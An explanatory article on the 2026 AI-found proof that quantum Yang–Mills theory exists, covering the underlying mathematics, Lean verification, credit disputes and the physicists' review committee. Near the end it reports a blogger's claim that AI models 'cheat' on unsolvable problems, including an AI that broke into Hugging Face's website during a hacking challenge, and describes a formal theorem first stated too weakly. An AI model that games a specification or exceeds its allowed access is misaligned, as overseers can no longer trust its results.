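# Reactions to the AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists

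## What it means for quantum Yang–Mills theory to exist

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical core of the standard account of the nuclear forces. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down its equations in 1954, and physicists have long calculated with the quantum version and tested the results in particle accelerators. But nobody had proved that the quantum theory is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal AI models had found such a proof, and in November five physicists who had checked it accepted it. Much of what people then said about the result depends on the meaning of "exists", which is a technical term here.

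### The field and its action

In quantum field theory, particles are excitations of fields. The photon is an excitation of the electromagnetic field. Photons carry no electric charge, so two beams of light cross almost without disturbing each other. Gluons, which carry the strong force between quarks, also carry the charge that this force acts on, so they act on each other. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, a Russian explainer, compares them to streams of liquid that form eddies where they meet. This self-interaction distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from electromagnetism and causes most of the mathematical difficulty.

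A Yang–Mills field A attaches four matrices to every point of spacetime, one for each direction. Which matrices can appear depends on the gauge group, the group of internal symmetries of the theory. For the strong force the gauge group is SU(3), the unitary 3×3 matrices with determinant 1. From A one computes the field strength:

Fⱼₖ = ∂ⱼAₖ − ∂ₖAⱼ + [Aⱼ, Aₖ]

Here ∂ⱼ means the rate of change in direction j, and the bracket is the commutator, [B, C] = BC − CB. In electromagnetism the matrices are single numbers, so the commutator is zero and F is the electric and magnetic field. For SU(3) the order of multiplication matters, so the commutator remains, and through it the field acts on itself. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official text of the prize problem, write the same formula as F = dA + A∧A.

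The action condenses a whole field configuration into one number,

S(A) = (1/4g²) ∫ |F(x)|² dx,

where |F|² adds up the squares of all components of the field strength and g is the coupling, the strength with which the field acts on itself. Classical physics picks out the configurations at which the action is stationary. The quantum theory takes in every configuration, smooth or wild. In its Euclidean form, which treats time as a fourth direction of space, each configuration gets the weight e^(−S), and the average of a quantity O is

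⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)) dA,

with Z chosen so that the weights add up to one.

The problem is dA, which means integrating over the value of the field at every point of spacetime. That is infinitely many variables, and the ordinary notion of volume does not extend to infinitely many dimensions. (In n dimensions, a cube of side 2 holds 2ⁿ cubes of side 1, and that number grows without limit as n increases.) Chatterjee (2018), in *Yang-Mills for probabilists*, points out that any naive definition of this volume makes Z infinite, so the formula divides by infinity. Gauge symmetry adds to the problem because infinitely many different fields A describe the same physical situation, and the integral counts all of them.

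Mathematicians had met a similar difficulty with Brownian motion, the jittering path of a grain in water. The formal integral over all paths has no direct meaning, so they gave it one by taking random walks with shorter and shorter steps. *The Yang–Mills measure on compact surfaces as a universal scaling limit* (2026) draws this comparison for Yang–Mills theory on two-dimensional surfaces. The standard plan in four dimensions is similar. One replaces the meaningless integral with a finite one and studies what happens as the replacement gets finer and larger.

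### Wilson's lattice and its two limits

The physicist Kenneth Wilson supplied the finite replacement in 1974. Take a grid of points with spacing ε inside a finite box. On each edge between neighbouring points put a matrix U from the gauge group, and give the same edge travelled backwards the inverse matrix. Then go round each smallest square of the grid, a plaquette, and multiply the four matrices in order to get Uₚ. Where there is no field this product is the identity matrix, and its distance from the identity measures the field strength through the square. For SU(3) the weight of a configuration is

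exp[ −(6/g²) Σₚ (1 − ⅓ Re Tr Uₚ) ],

where the sum runs over all plaquettes, Tr adds the diagonal entries of a matrix and Re takes the real part.

The box has finitely many edges and the gauge group has a finite total volume, so the average is an ordinary integral that a computer can estimate. To relate Wilson's formula to the original action, Chatterjee sets U = e^(εA) on each edge and expands the product around a plaquette. The result is ε⁴ times the square of the field strength, up to a constant, plus errors of order ε⁵, so the sum over plaquettes approximates the action integral. Wilson's formula also keeps gauge symmetry exact on the grid. *The leading term of the Yang-Mills free energy* (2016), also by Chatterjee, gives this as the reason for the formula's particular form, though other formulas keep the symmetry too.

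The continuum limit is what the lattice theory tends to as the grid spacing ε shrinks to zero. Plaquettes influence each other less the farther apart they are, and the correlation length is the distance over which this influence dies away. If it stayed at ten grid steps, say, while ε went to zero, it would shrink to zero too, and nothing at one point of the continuum would be related to anything at another. So one has to adjust the coupling as the grid shrinks, so that the correlation length spans more and more grid steps but stays fixed in centimetres.

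In four dimensions, the classical calculation gives no adjustment to the coupling g as the lattice spacing ε shrinks, because the powers of ε cancel, but quantum fluctuations make an adjustment necessary. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, discovered asymptotic freedom: the coupling of a Yang–Mills theory such as that of the strong force gets weaker at shorter distances. On the lattice this means that 6/g² has to rise without bound as ε falls. Physicists expect it to rise like the logarithm of 1/ε, although Chatterjee noted in 2018 that some doubted this and that the question was mathematically open.

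For SU(3) the rate is easy to work out at one-loop order, which keeps only the first quantum correction. The textbook formula is

6/g² = 12 × (11/16π²) × ln(1/εΛ),

where Λ is a fixed scale, the inverse of some physical length. The factor in front of the logarithm comes to about 0.836. Halving the spacing adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the logarithm, and so raises 6/g² by 0.836 × 0.693, or about 0.58. Start at 6/g² = 6, where g² = 1. After ten halvings the spacing is 1,024 times smaller, yet 6/g² has only reached about 11.8 and g² has only come down to about 0.51. The coupling creeps towards zero, and the continuum theory, which is not free of interaction, lies at the end of that creep. A physicist can use the one-loop formula and estimate the error. A proof has to control everything the formula leaves out, at all spacings at once.

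A computer simulation can use a finite box, provided it is comfortably larger than a proton, but the axioms require all the symmetries of special relativity, which only unbounded spacetime has. A construction must therefore take the infinite-volume limit, in which the box grows without end. Chatterjee warns that this limit may not be unique, in which case boxes that grow in different ways could lead to different theories. A general compactness argument can show that some sequence of approximations converges without making clear what it converges to. Jaffe and Witten do not accept this as existence unless other techniques establish the properties of the limit.

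### Axioms, the mass gap and the prize problem

These properties come from two standard lists. Arthur Wightman and Lars Gårding drew up the first, for quantum fields in ordinary spacetime. It starts with a Hilbert space, the space of the system's possible states, on which the symmetries of special relativity act. No state may have negative energy, and exactly one state, the vacuum, must look the same to every observer. The fields are operators on this space, and fields in two regions that no light signal can connect must be independent of each other.

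A lattice calculation produces averages in a Euclidean space without real time. In the 1970s, Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader listed conditions under which a theory of Wightman's type can be reconstructed from such averages. The crucial condition is reflection positivity. When any observable in the later half of spacetime is multiplied by its mirror image in the earlier half, the average of the product must not be negative. In the reconstructed theory, that average is the squared length of a state, so a negative value would mean negative probabilities. Wilson's lattice has this property from the outset, which Jaffe and Witten consider a major advantage because few methods exist to restore it once an approximation has destroyed it.

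The axioms alone do not single out Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians knew from the beginning that a field whose particles pass through one another without interacting also satisfies them. Jaffe and Witten therefore also require the theory to be non-trivial, its operators to correspond to gauge-invariant expressions in the field strength F, and its behaviour at short distances to match the predictions of asymptotic freedom. They require non-triviality because an interaction can disappear in the continuum limit. This happens in five or more dimensions for the simplest self-interacting field, a single field with a fourth-power term in its energy, and Jaffe and Witten found persuasive the evidence that it also happens in four.

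The mass gap is a further property that the axioms do not imply. If the vacuum has energy zero, the theory has a mass gap when there are no energy levels between 0 and some number Δ > 0. Electromagnetism has no gap, because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. Classical Yang–Mills waves also travel at the speed of light and have no gap, yet the nuclear force has a very short range, which requires one. So the quantum theory has to produce a gap that does not appear in the classical equations. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese explainer from the day after the announcement, compares the vacuum to a drum that has a lowest note. On the lattice, a gap corresponds to a correlation length that stays finite in physical units. Simulations strongly suggest that the gap exists, but Jaffe and Witten knew of no convincing theoretical calculation of it, even one well short of a proof.

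Jaffe and Witten's text describes one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in Paris on 24 May 2000. According to Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles in *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the seven-million-dollar prize fund is divided equally among the problems, and there is no time limit. Jaffe and Witten ask a solver to prove, for every compact simple gauge group, that "a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on R⁴" (unbounded four-dimensional space) and that this theory has a mass gap Δ greater than zero. To count as existing, the theory must satisfy axioms at least as strong as those of Wightman or of Osterwalder and Schrader. The compact simple groups include SU(2) and SU(3) but not U(1), the group of electromagnetism. The problem also excludes quarks, so even a complete solution would concern pure Yang–Mills theory and not quantum chromodynamics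 (QCD), the full theory of the strong force.

The problem has two parts, existence and the mass gap, but the people who posed it did not expect the two to be entirely separate. They thought that proving a gap uniformly for boxes of every size would presumably make it possible to take the infinite-volume limit, which existence requires. At least part of the work on the gap would then come before the proof of existence was complete.

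### Why the proof could wait

Before 2026, mathematicians had carried out the whole programme only for easier theories. In the 1970s they constructed self-interacting fields in two dimensions and then in three, and proved that these satisfied the axioms. For Yang–Mills theory, they had made the most progress in two dimensions. Chatterjee wrote in 2016 that three and four dimensions had proved more challenging. When Jaffe and Witten set the problem, nobody knew of any non-trivial relativistic field theory in four dimensions that satisfied the axioms.

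OpenAI's proof builds on what had been the deepest work on the four-dimensional case, done by the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. Balaban averaged the field over small blocks of the lattice, rescaled the result so that the blocks became the new grid points, and repeated this from the finest scale upwards. His estimates did not deteriorate as the original spacing went to zero. He did this first in three dimensions and then in four, always in a finite box with opposite faces joined. Jaffe and Witten saw ample indication that the construction in such a box could be finished. It still lacked control over the averages of gauge-invariant quantities and a way to reach infinite volume, and they knew of no method for the second.

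Physicists meanwhile used the theory without any of this. At short distances the coupling is weak, and approximations in powers of g² work well. At longer distances they use simulations on Wilson's lattice, which Chatterjee says predict the masses of hadrons (protons, neutrons and their relatives) very accurately. Each simulation runs at a finite spacing in a finite box, so it doesn't require the limits to exist in a mathematician's sense, only that the results stabilise as the grid gets finer, which they do. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a physicist's blog, allows one exception, a controversial corner case where only a proof would convince sceptics and physicists had none to offer.

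The lack of rigorous foundations hindered mathematics more than physics. Witten (2003), in *Physical law and the quest for mathematical understanding*, held that most of quantum field theory's influence on mathematics was still to come because its foundations were not yet well understood.

Few people worked on the problem, despite its million-dollar prize. According to the blog 4gravitons, most physicists did not know enough mathematics, most mathematicians did not know enough physics, and those who knew both saw a problem that looked too hard, not very urgent and a poor basis for a career. The blogger says they did not understand this kind of research, but their impression fits Jaffe and Witten's description of a huge literature and complicated methods. The blogger also suggests people were put off because the field seemed, from outside, full of rival assumptions and objections to them,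 so that one person could be sure of having solved the problem while another found the solution worthless. A proof would therefore have to persuade people that it had answered the right question.

### What a Lean check certifies

OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof of that statement. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic, so readers no longer have to search the proof for gaps. The checker itself could still have a fault, and Lean has had one, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions. Xena is a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, and the post is mostly about a different and more common difficulty.

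The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement says what was intended. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since the kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement.

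The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a definition that is slightly too loose can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Suppose someone formalised the claim that a quantum field theory satisfying Wightman's axioms exists in four dimensions. The free field is enough to prove this, and Lean would correctly certify the proof, but the result would have nothing to do with Yang–Mills theory. Since the code would contain no errors, only a person who knows the physics could notice that the formal statement leaves out what its author meant.

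This also takes a long time to check. Xena cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library, not counting any proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought so. Guu (2026), drawing on experience with a large formalisation in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, sees no technical solution. Someone has to judge whether the definitions express the intended mathematics, and everyone else has to trust that judgement.

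Such a judgement is hard to make for Yang–Mills theory. When Jaffe and Witten wrote, there was no agreed precise definition of a quantum gauge theory in four dimensions, so whoever formalises the theorem has to choose one. The five physicists who received OpenAI's proof spent the first days of November on this point, according to the second of their statements titled *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In their fourth statement, on 25 November, they wrote that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

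The Clay problem has two parts, existence and the mass gap. OpenAI's model proved existence, but the mass gap remained unproved and, as Antipov noted on 1 December 2026, nobody had won the million-dollar prize.

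## The announcement of 26 October 2026 and the disputes that preceded it

Yang–Mills was the second Millennium Prize Problem for which OpenAI announced a proof in the autumn of 2026. The first proof, about the motion of fluids, had led to a public dispute over whose work it was based on. A month later OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once, and an association of mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with the company. So when OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills proof on 26 October, many readers already wanted to know where its model had got its ideas and who was supposed to make sense of its output.

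### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids with friction. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in unbounded three-dimensional space can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. On the morning of 8 September, OpenAI announced that it can, and that Lean had checked the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that work on their own and message each other, found the proof in 88 hours. A second model took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

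Twelve hours earlier, just before midnight, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced closely related results. Buckmaster had worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can develop a singularity. They had meant to write it up more elegantly, but word of their progress leaked to OpenAI and they released it earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he called "AI slop".

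OpenAI confirmed part of this story. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the company said that it began its effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it then set its new internal model to work on the remaining ones. Yang–Mills was one of those, so the model may have started on it at the same time. The rumours were exaggerated, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI could act on a rumour very fast. Nearly 100 agents first worked on Euler for about 50 hours. Together with the 88 and 17 hours for Navier–Stokes, that makes 155 hours, or about six and a half days, which just fits between 1 September and the announcement. At that speed, news that somebody is close to a solution is valuable even without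 any mathematics, because a company can use it to decide where to use its computing power.

Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had reached OpenAI. He alleged that the company had adopted the pair's method, and he asked whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had played a role. He also said that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge from the author list because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck replied "Why would you ruin your career?" when he threatened to make their exchanges public.

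At a press briefing, Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes him as saying OpenAI had not used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models. He added that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote more broadly that the two approaches "appear to be different". That is hard to reconcile with Scientific American's report that the methods were similar for the full Navier–Stokes problem.

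The similarity is weak evidence of copying, however, because both teams started from the same human work. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had developed a way to build a singular flow from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. The method appeared in Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, and by 2023 they had used it to produce singularities in a version of the Euler equations. The prize problem requires the external force that drives the fluid to be smooth, but combining the layers destroyed that smoothness. The remaining step was to find layers that kept the force smooth, and both AI-assisted teams appear to have done so. Two groups working on the same step from the same papers can easily produce similar proofs without any contact. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa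 the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

A company may have trained its model on someone's conversations even if it never put that person's proof into a prompt. OpenAI said that it had not accessed the pair's specific user data while it was looking for the proof. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it could not rule this out. Nobody outside the company could check, and ideas are hard to trace through a trained model. Even if Buckmaster was wrong about Navier–Stokes, researchers who try out unpublished ideas on a company's model have reason to worry about that admission.

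OpenAI conceded priority for the three-dimensional Euler result to Buckmaster and Alpöge but claimed priority for the Navier–Stokes result. It said it did not intend to claim the prize money.

### The Advisory Group and the release of 6 October

The argument soon spread from one proof to how AI companies deal with mathematics. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, wrote a joint letter. On 21 September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) introduced itself in a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. One of its nine members was Edward Witten, who had written the official text of the Yang–Mills problem with Arthur Jaffe. OpenAI had approached some of the nine about an external advisory board, and they decided, with the company's agreement, to form an independent group instead. The members take no payment, offer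 advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, and publish their recommendations, but they have no power to enforce them.

OpenAI had told them that its internal model had produced a large number of significant results, and their first, urgent task was to advise it on how to release these results. OpenAI released the manuscripts on 6 October. The headline of China Youth Daily's (中国青年报) *OpenAI公开722篇AI数学手稿* (2026) put their number at 722 and reported the view of Xi Nanhua, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that such releases were a shock to academic norms but that a new consensus was forming.

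The Association for Human Mathematics was much less patient. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), issued the next day, it wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called the publication of so many files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring it. According to the Association, the group's first advisory statement opened by recommending that frontier AI companies not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

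That accusation confuses the question of which problems a company should attempt with the question of how it should publish its results. The recommendation is about the first, but by 21 September OpenAI already had the results, and the group had taken on advising it how to publish them. A company could fully follow good advice on publication and still disregard the advice not to produce such results. The distinction matters because OpenAI's plan of 26 October dealt almost entirely with publication.

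### Three discoveries and a series of physics claims

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries. The first was in harmonic analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks functions up into waves. DoNews explains that the model proved the local smoothing conjecture in all dimensions, and with it two other well-known conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and Kakeya's, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The second, in computer science, was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. According to this hypothesis, the time any method needs to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many results on the difficulty of other problems assume it.

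The Yang–Mills result was part of the third discovery in OpenAI's post, whose heading, "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model", did not mention Yang–Mills by name. According to DoNews's summary, the claims started with pure Yang–Mills theory, continued to QCD and ended with a grand unified theory that can describe the Standard Model at very small scales. A proof of the first claim does not prove the others.

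Quarks weaken asymptotic freedom in QCD. In the one-loop formula for SU(3), n kinds of quark change the factor 11 to 11 − 2n/3. The six known kinds reduce it to 7, so the coupling still goes to zero, but more slowly. With 17 kinds, the factor would be negative and the theory would no longer be asymptotically free. The physical argument for a continuum limit in pure Yang–Mills theory therefore still applies to QCD, but a proof has to control the quark fields as well as the gluons.

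The Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, is harder still. Its gauge group includes a U(1) part whose coupling grows at short distances, so physicists suspect that the model has no interacting continuum limit. It would then need a completion, a larger theory that remains well defined at the shortest distances and looks like the Standard Model at longer ones. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the classic candidate in 1974, a theory with the single gauge group SU(5), which contains all three parts of the Standard Model's group. Its coupling can go to zero at short distances. But the theory is chiral, so its left-handed and right-handed particles interact differently, and the simplest ways of putting a left-handed particle on a lattice produce an unwanted right-handed partner.

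A completion must also match what is observed at longer distances. SU(5) has 5² − 1 = 24 force-carrying fields, while the Standard Model has 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. Nobody has observed the other 12, so a realistic theory has to make them extremely heavy. The usual models do this with a Higgs field that breaks the SU(5) symmetry, and use a second Higgs field to give mass to the carriers of the weak force.

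On 25 November theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a critic without naming them. The critic quoted OpenAI as claiming to have proved the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics", and called this "simply fraudulent". The critic wrote that the SU(5) construction had no Higgs field and did not address symmetry breaking, so it had nothing to do with the Standard Model.

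If that description is right, the word "completion" was an overstatement. Symmetry can in principle break without a Higgs field, through strong forces among the matter particles, but someone would have to show that this happens here and that the result resembles the Standard Model. The missing Higgs field doesn't support the charge of fraud, because it isn't evidence of an intention to deceive. The objection also doesn't affect pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no Higgs field and doesn't need one.

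The difference between the whole package and its first part was easy to miss. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, described KITP member David Gross as chairing a collaboration to interpret a result on QCD and completions of the Standard Model, and called the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory a "subproblem" of that result. The proof that Gross's committee accepted in November concerned only this subproblem. When the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, it marked every item as unassessed.

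### What the new plan answered

OpenAI wrote that its way of releasing results was still changing in response to feedback, and that the manuscripts were best understood as "a form of raw research data". To help people understand them, it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each of whom would organise a group to study one of the three discoveries. According to DoNews, each group had to read and verify the proof, write an accessible explanation, check which earlier work the proof drew on, and decide how to make the material public. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each discovery. For the physics discovery, Gross's group chose to withhold the proof until the group had checked it and written a decent explanation.

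This answered several of the earlier complaints. Readers now faced three discoveries instead of 722 manuscripts, and each came with people whose job was to explain it. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw data, which brought it closer to the Association's view that a pile of files is not scholarship. The check on earlier work, if the groups did it thoroughly, addressed the question of credit that Fefferman and Buckmaster had raised on behalf of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Human experts could also check that each formal theorem matched the claim made for it.

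The plan did not address the objection to doing the work at all. OpenAI had again used an internal model to work on a famous problem, against the advice that the Association attributed to the Advisory Group. Douglas and other physicists later wrote that they had "neither expected nor solicited" the claim. The plan also depended on more researchers agreeing to work on OpenAI's results, although the Association had urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Outside experts could examine a finished proof but could not tell from it what data the model had been trained on, so the plan did nothing for researchers who worried about the fate of their unpublished ideas.

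OpenAI's decision to approach Gross also invited suspicion. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of asymptotic freedom but, as 4gravitons pointed out, is not known for this kind of mathematical work. The blogger thought OpenAI was pretty clearly seeking the approval of someone whom theoretical physicists regard as a pillar of their community. That may well be true, but the check still had value. Gross chose the rest of the group himself, and it included Jaffe, who had spent much of his career on the rigorous construction of quantum fields. The Advisory Group also grew out of an invitation from OpenAI, but it was set up so that it could advise any company. Gross's committee began with one company's proof, although it later offered to look at other people's work on the problem too.

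### Sussman and Alpöge

4gravitons observes that AI has made famous problems more tempting, because people no longer have to devote a career to becoming the right kind of expert before they try one. Among those who tried Yang–Mills were Ethan Sussman, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge, whose work with Buckmaster had been at the centre of the September quarrel. They put their work in progress in a public repository called "Yang–Mills LLM experiment" (LLM stands for large language model) on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was online by the first week of November, when 4gravitons linked to it.

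OpenAI said little about how its model found the proof, but it gave a rough timeline. The timeline places OpenAI's result before Sussman and Alpöge posted theirs, and 4gravitons concluded that OpenAI "got there first", much as it had with Navier–Stokes.

The timeline makes that conclusion reasonable for the finished proof. If the order is right, OpenAI's model cannot have copied the files in the repository, because they were not yet public. But the timeline compares the date of OpenAI's private result with the date Sussman and Alpöge made their unfinished work public. It does not show when they had their main ideas, or whether either side knew what the other was doing. The dates also come from OpenAI itself. Gross can confirm that the company had a proof when it gave him one, but not anything that happened earlier.

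The comparison with Navier–Stokes is also weaker than it appears. In September, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a complete, checked theorem on the Euler equations, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had proved it first. For Yang–Mills, Sussman and Alpöge had posted an attempt still in progress, so there was no finished theorem on which OpenAI could concede priority. Priority for individual steps could still be disputed if the two approaches overlapped, but nobody could compare them while OpenAI's proof remained with the committee.

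## Reactions while the proof was withheld, 27 October to early November

For about two weeks after the announcement, people outside a small group had to judge the Yang–Mills proof without reading it. OpenAI had let David Gross's committee decide when to publish, and the committee wanted to check the proof first. People couldn't discuss the mathematics, so they argued about the committee and its reasons for withholding the proof.

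### The five members

Instead of posting the proof online, OpenAI approached Gross, who helped to found string theory. Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. OpenAI presumably counted on people's high regard for Gross, but 4gravitons notes that some people consider him arrogant.

Jaffe knew the most about this kind of proof. He and James Glimm had constructed some of the first interacting quantum fields that satisfy the axioms, in two-dimensional spacetime. Douglas had followed progress on the problem for twenty years, written a status report on it for the Clay Institute, and tried to interest more people in mathematically deep questions like it.

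The blogger knew Klebanov and Nekrasov as smart, mathematically savvy physicists but was not aware of any direct connection between them and the existence problem. Both have done work related to Yang–Mills theory. Klebanov is known for describing strongly interacting gauge theories using strings, and Nekrasov found exact formulas in supersymmetric versions of Yang–Mills theory, which contain extra particles that make some calculations easier. But neither is known for constructing a theory rigorously starting from a lattice.

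That matters less than it seems, because Lean had already checked the individual steps. The committee had to determine whether the definitions in the code described Yang–Mills theory, and people who know how the theory should behave are well placed to do that. But the check on earlier work requires someone who knows the technical papers of Balaban and others well enough to recognise their ideas in a new form. On this committee, that was most likely Jaffe. Mathematicians with more recent experience of the rigorous theory, such as Sourav Chatterjee and Martin Hairer, were not members.

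### The statements and the rules

In its first statement, the committee said that it had not asked for OpenAI's claim and felt responsible for checking it carefully before distributing the proof. It also intended to explain the result. In the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, Pearl (2026) quoted OpenAI's remark that the physicists would "instead work on writing it up themselves".

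A few experts can check a formal statement against the standard definitions in days or weeks, but writing a readable account of a very long machine-written proof might take months. If the committee had waited for both, nobody could have said when the proof would appear.

The second statement, on 3 November, partly resolved this. Douglas and colleagues wrote that they were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. They were comparing its definitions and problem statements with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. They were also checking that the Lean proof agreed with the informal one, since the two could otherwise prove different theorems. They said the work was going well and that they hoped to release the Lean proof the following week.

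On 5 November, the French technology site Numerama reported that the 1,147 pages would have to wait (Lausson 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Outsiders would therefore get the code first. They could use it to examine the definitions and confirm that the theorem followed from them. But code written for a machine is a poor guide to the ideas in a proof, so mathematicians who wanted to learn from the result would have to wait longer than those who only wanted to know whether it was true.

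According to Lausson's headline, the physicists had promised publication under pressure from mathematicians. The committee had only written "hopefully next week", and its statement did not mention pressure. Public criticism had begun a week earlier, so the timing fits Lausson's reading, but it would also fit if the committee was simply close to finishing its check.

The committee attached a list of its rules and procedures to the second statement. In the statement itself, it said it would announce any release of model-produced material a full day in advance. This notice gives all outsiders the same chance to prepare, so no journalist or competing researcher gets the files early as a favour, but people who already have the files keep their advantage.

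In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues also wrote that they should follow a policy they could apply to anyone, not only to OpenAI. Several people had accepted their offer to look at other work on the problem. These researchers kept control of their work and could publish it whenever they liked. Without this safeguard, a committee that held one secret proof while reading competing attempts could have ended up deciding who came first.

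### The request for immediate release

The first organised objection came early on 27 October, about six hours after Pearl's article appeared, when theHigherGeometer quoted a request for immediate release from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group expressed great respect for the scientists whom OpenAI had asked to lead the work, but said that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access".

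The group also pointed out that OpenAI had said it was delaying the release until the Lean version was complete, and now said that it was. The group concluded that there was "no scientific reason" to wait any longer. The dates support the first part of this argument. According to OpenAI's timeline, which Antipov gave in a Russian news report of 12 November, the model produced its first proof in September and finished the formal verification in October.

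The nine people behind this request were at least as well qualified as the committee to discuss such a proof. AGMAI includes Hairer, who has worked on Yang–Mills theory in two and three dimensions, and Timothy Gowers, who like Hairer has won a Fields Medal. Since Witten is also a member, the two authors of the official problem text, Jaffe and Witten, belonged to groups that disagreed about how to handle the first solution to half of it. (The request came from the group as a whole, so it does not reveal how strongly Witten in particular felt.)

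AGMAI had set out its general position a month earlier in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The paper drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians about an earlier case, in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. A clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations. This is good evidence that many mathematicians disliked such announcements, though annoyed people are more likely to fill in a survey, and a plurality can be less than half. It is weaker evidence about physicists, who, as Gross's committee later pointed out, had not yet discussed the question openly as a community.

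The same document contains an argument that favours the committee. Its list of mathematical norms includes the expectation that authors understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. They also give talks and answer questions. OpenAI's proof had no such authors, because a model had written it. The five physicists could reasonably think that somebody should understand the proof, or at least vouch for it, before its release. AGMAI accepted that human understanding was essential, but wanted everyone to be able to work towards it from the start.

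### Whether the check required secrecy

AGMAI's claim that no scientific reason remained was too strong, because Lean could not check whether the formal theorem was about Yang–Mills theory. According to 4gravitons, this is a particular worry with AI because a model is likely to "cheat" on a problem it cannot yet solve. The blogger's example was an AI that faced an impossible hacking challenge and broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a formal proof, the easiest way to cheat would be to choose a convenient definition. The committee found a fault of roughly this type. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, but the proof then passed stronger tests.

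But even a necessary check doesn't have to be done in secret. After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September, outside readers examined the Lean code and, as Pearl recalls, became concerned that it verified a weaker claim than the one in the company's text. They could raise this concern only because they had the code. The committee could have posted the Yang–Mills files on the first day, with a warning that nobody had yet compared the formal theorem with the physics. Others could then have looked for the same weakness while the committee made its own assessment, which would have taken just as long.

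According to Antipov, some mathematicians objected that the closed procedure hindered independent checking. Five people who work from the same files and discuss them with each other are likely to share some blind spots. The objection is serious, but it applied only until the committee published the Lean proof in November. Anyone could then repeat the check, so the harm was a delay of about two weeks.

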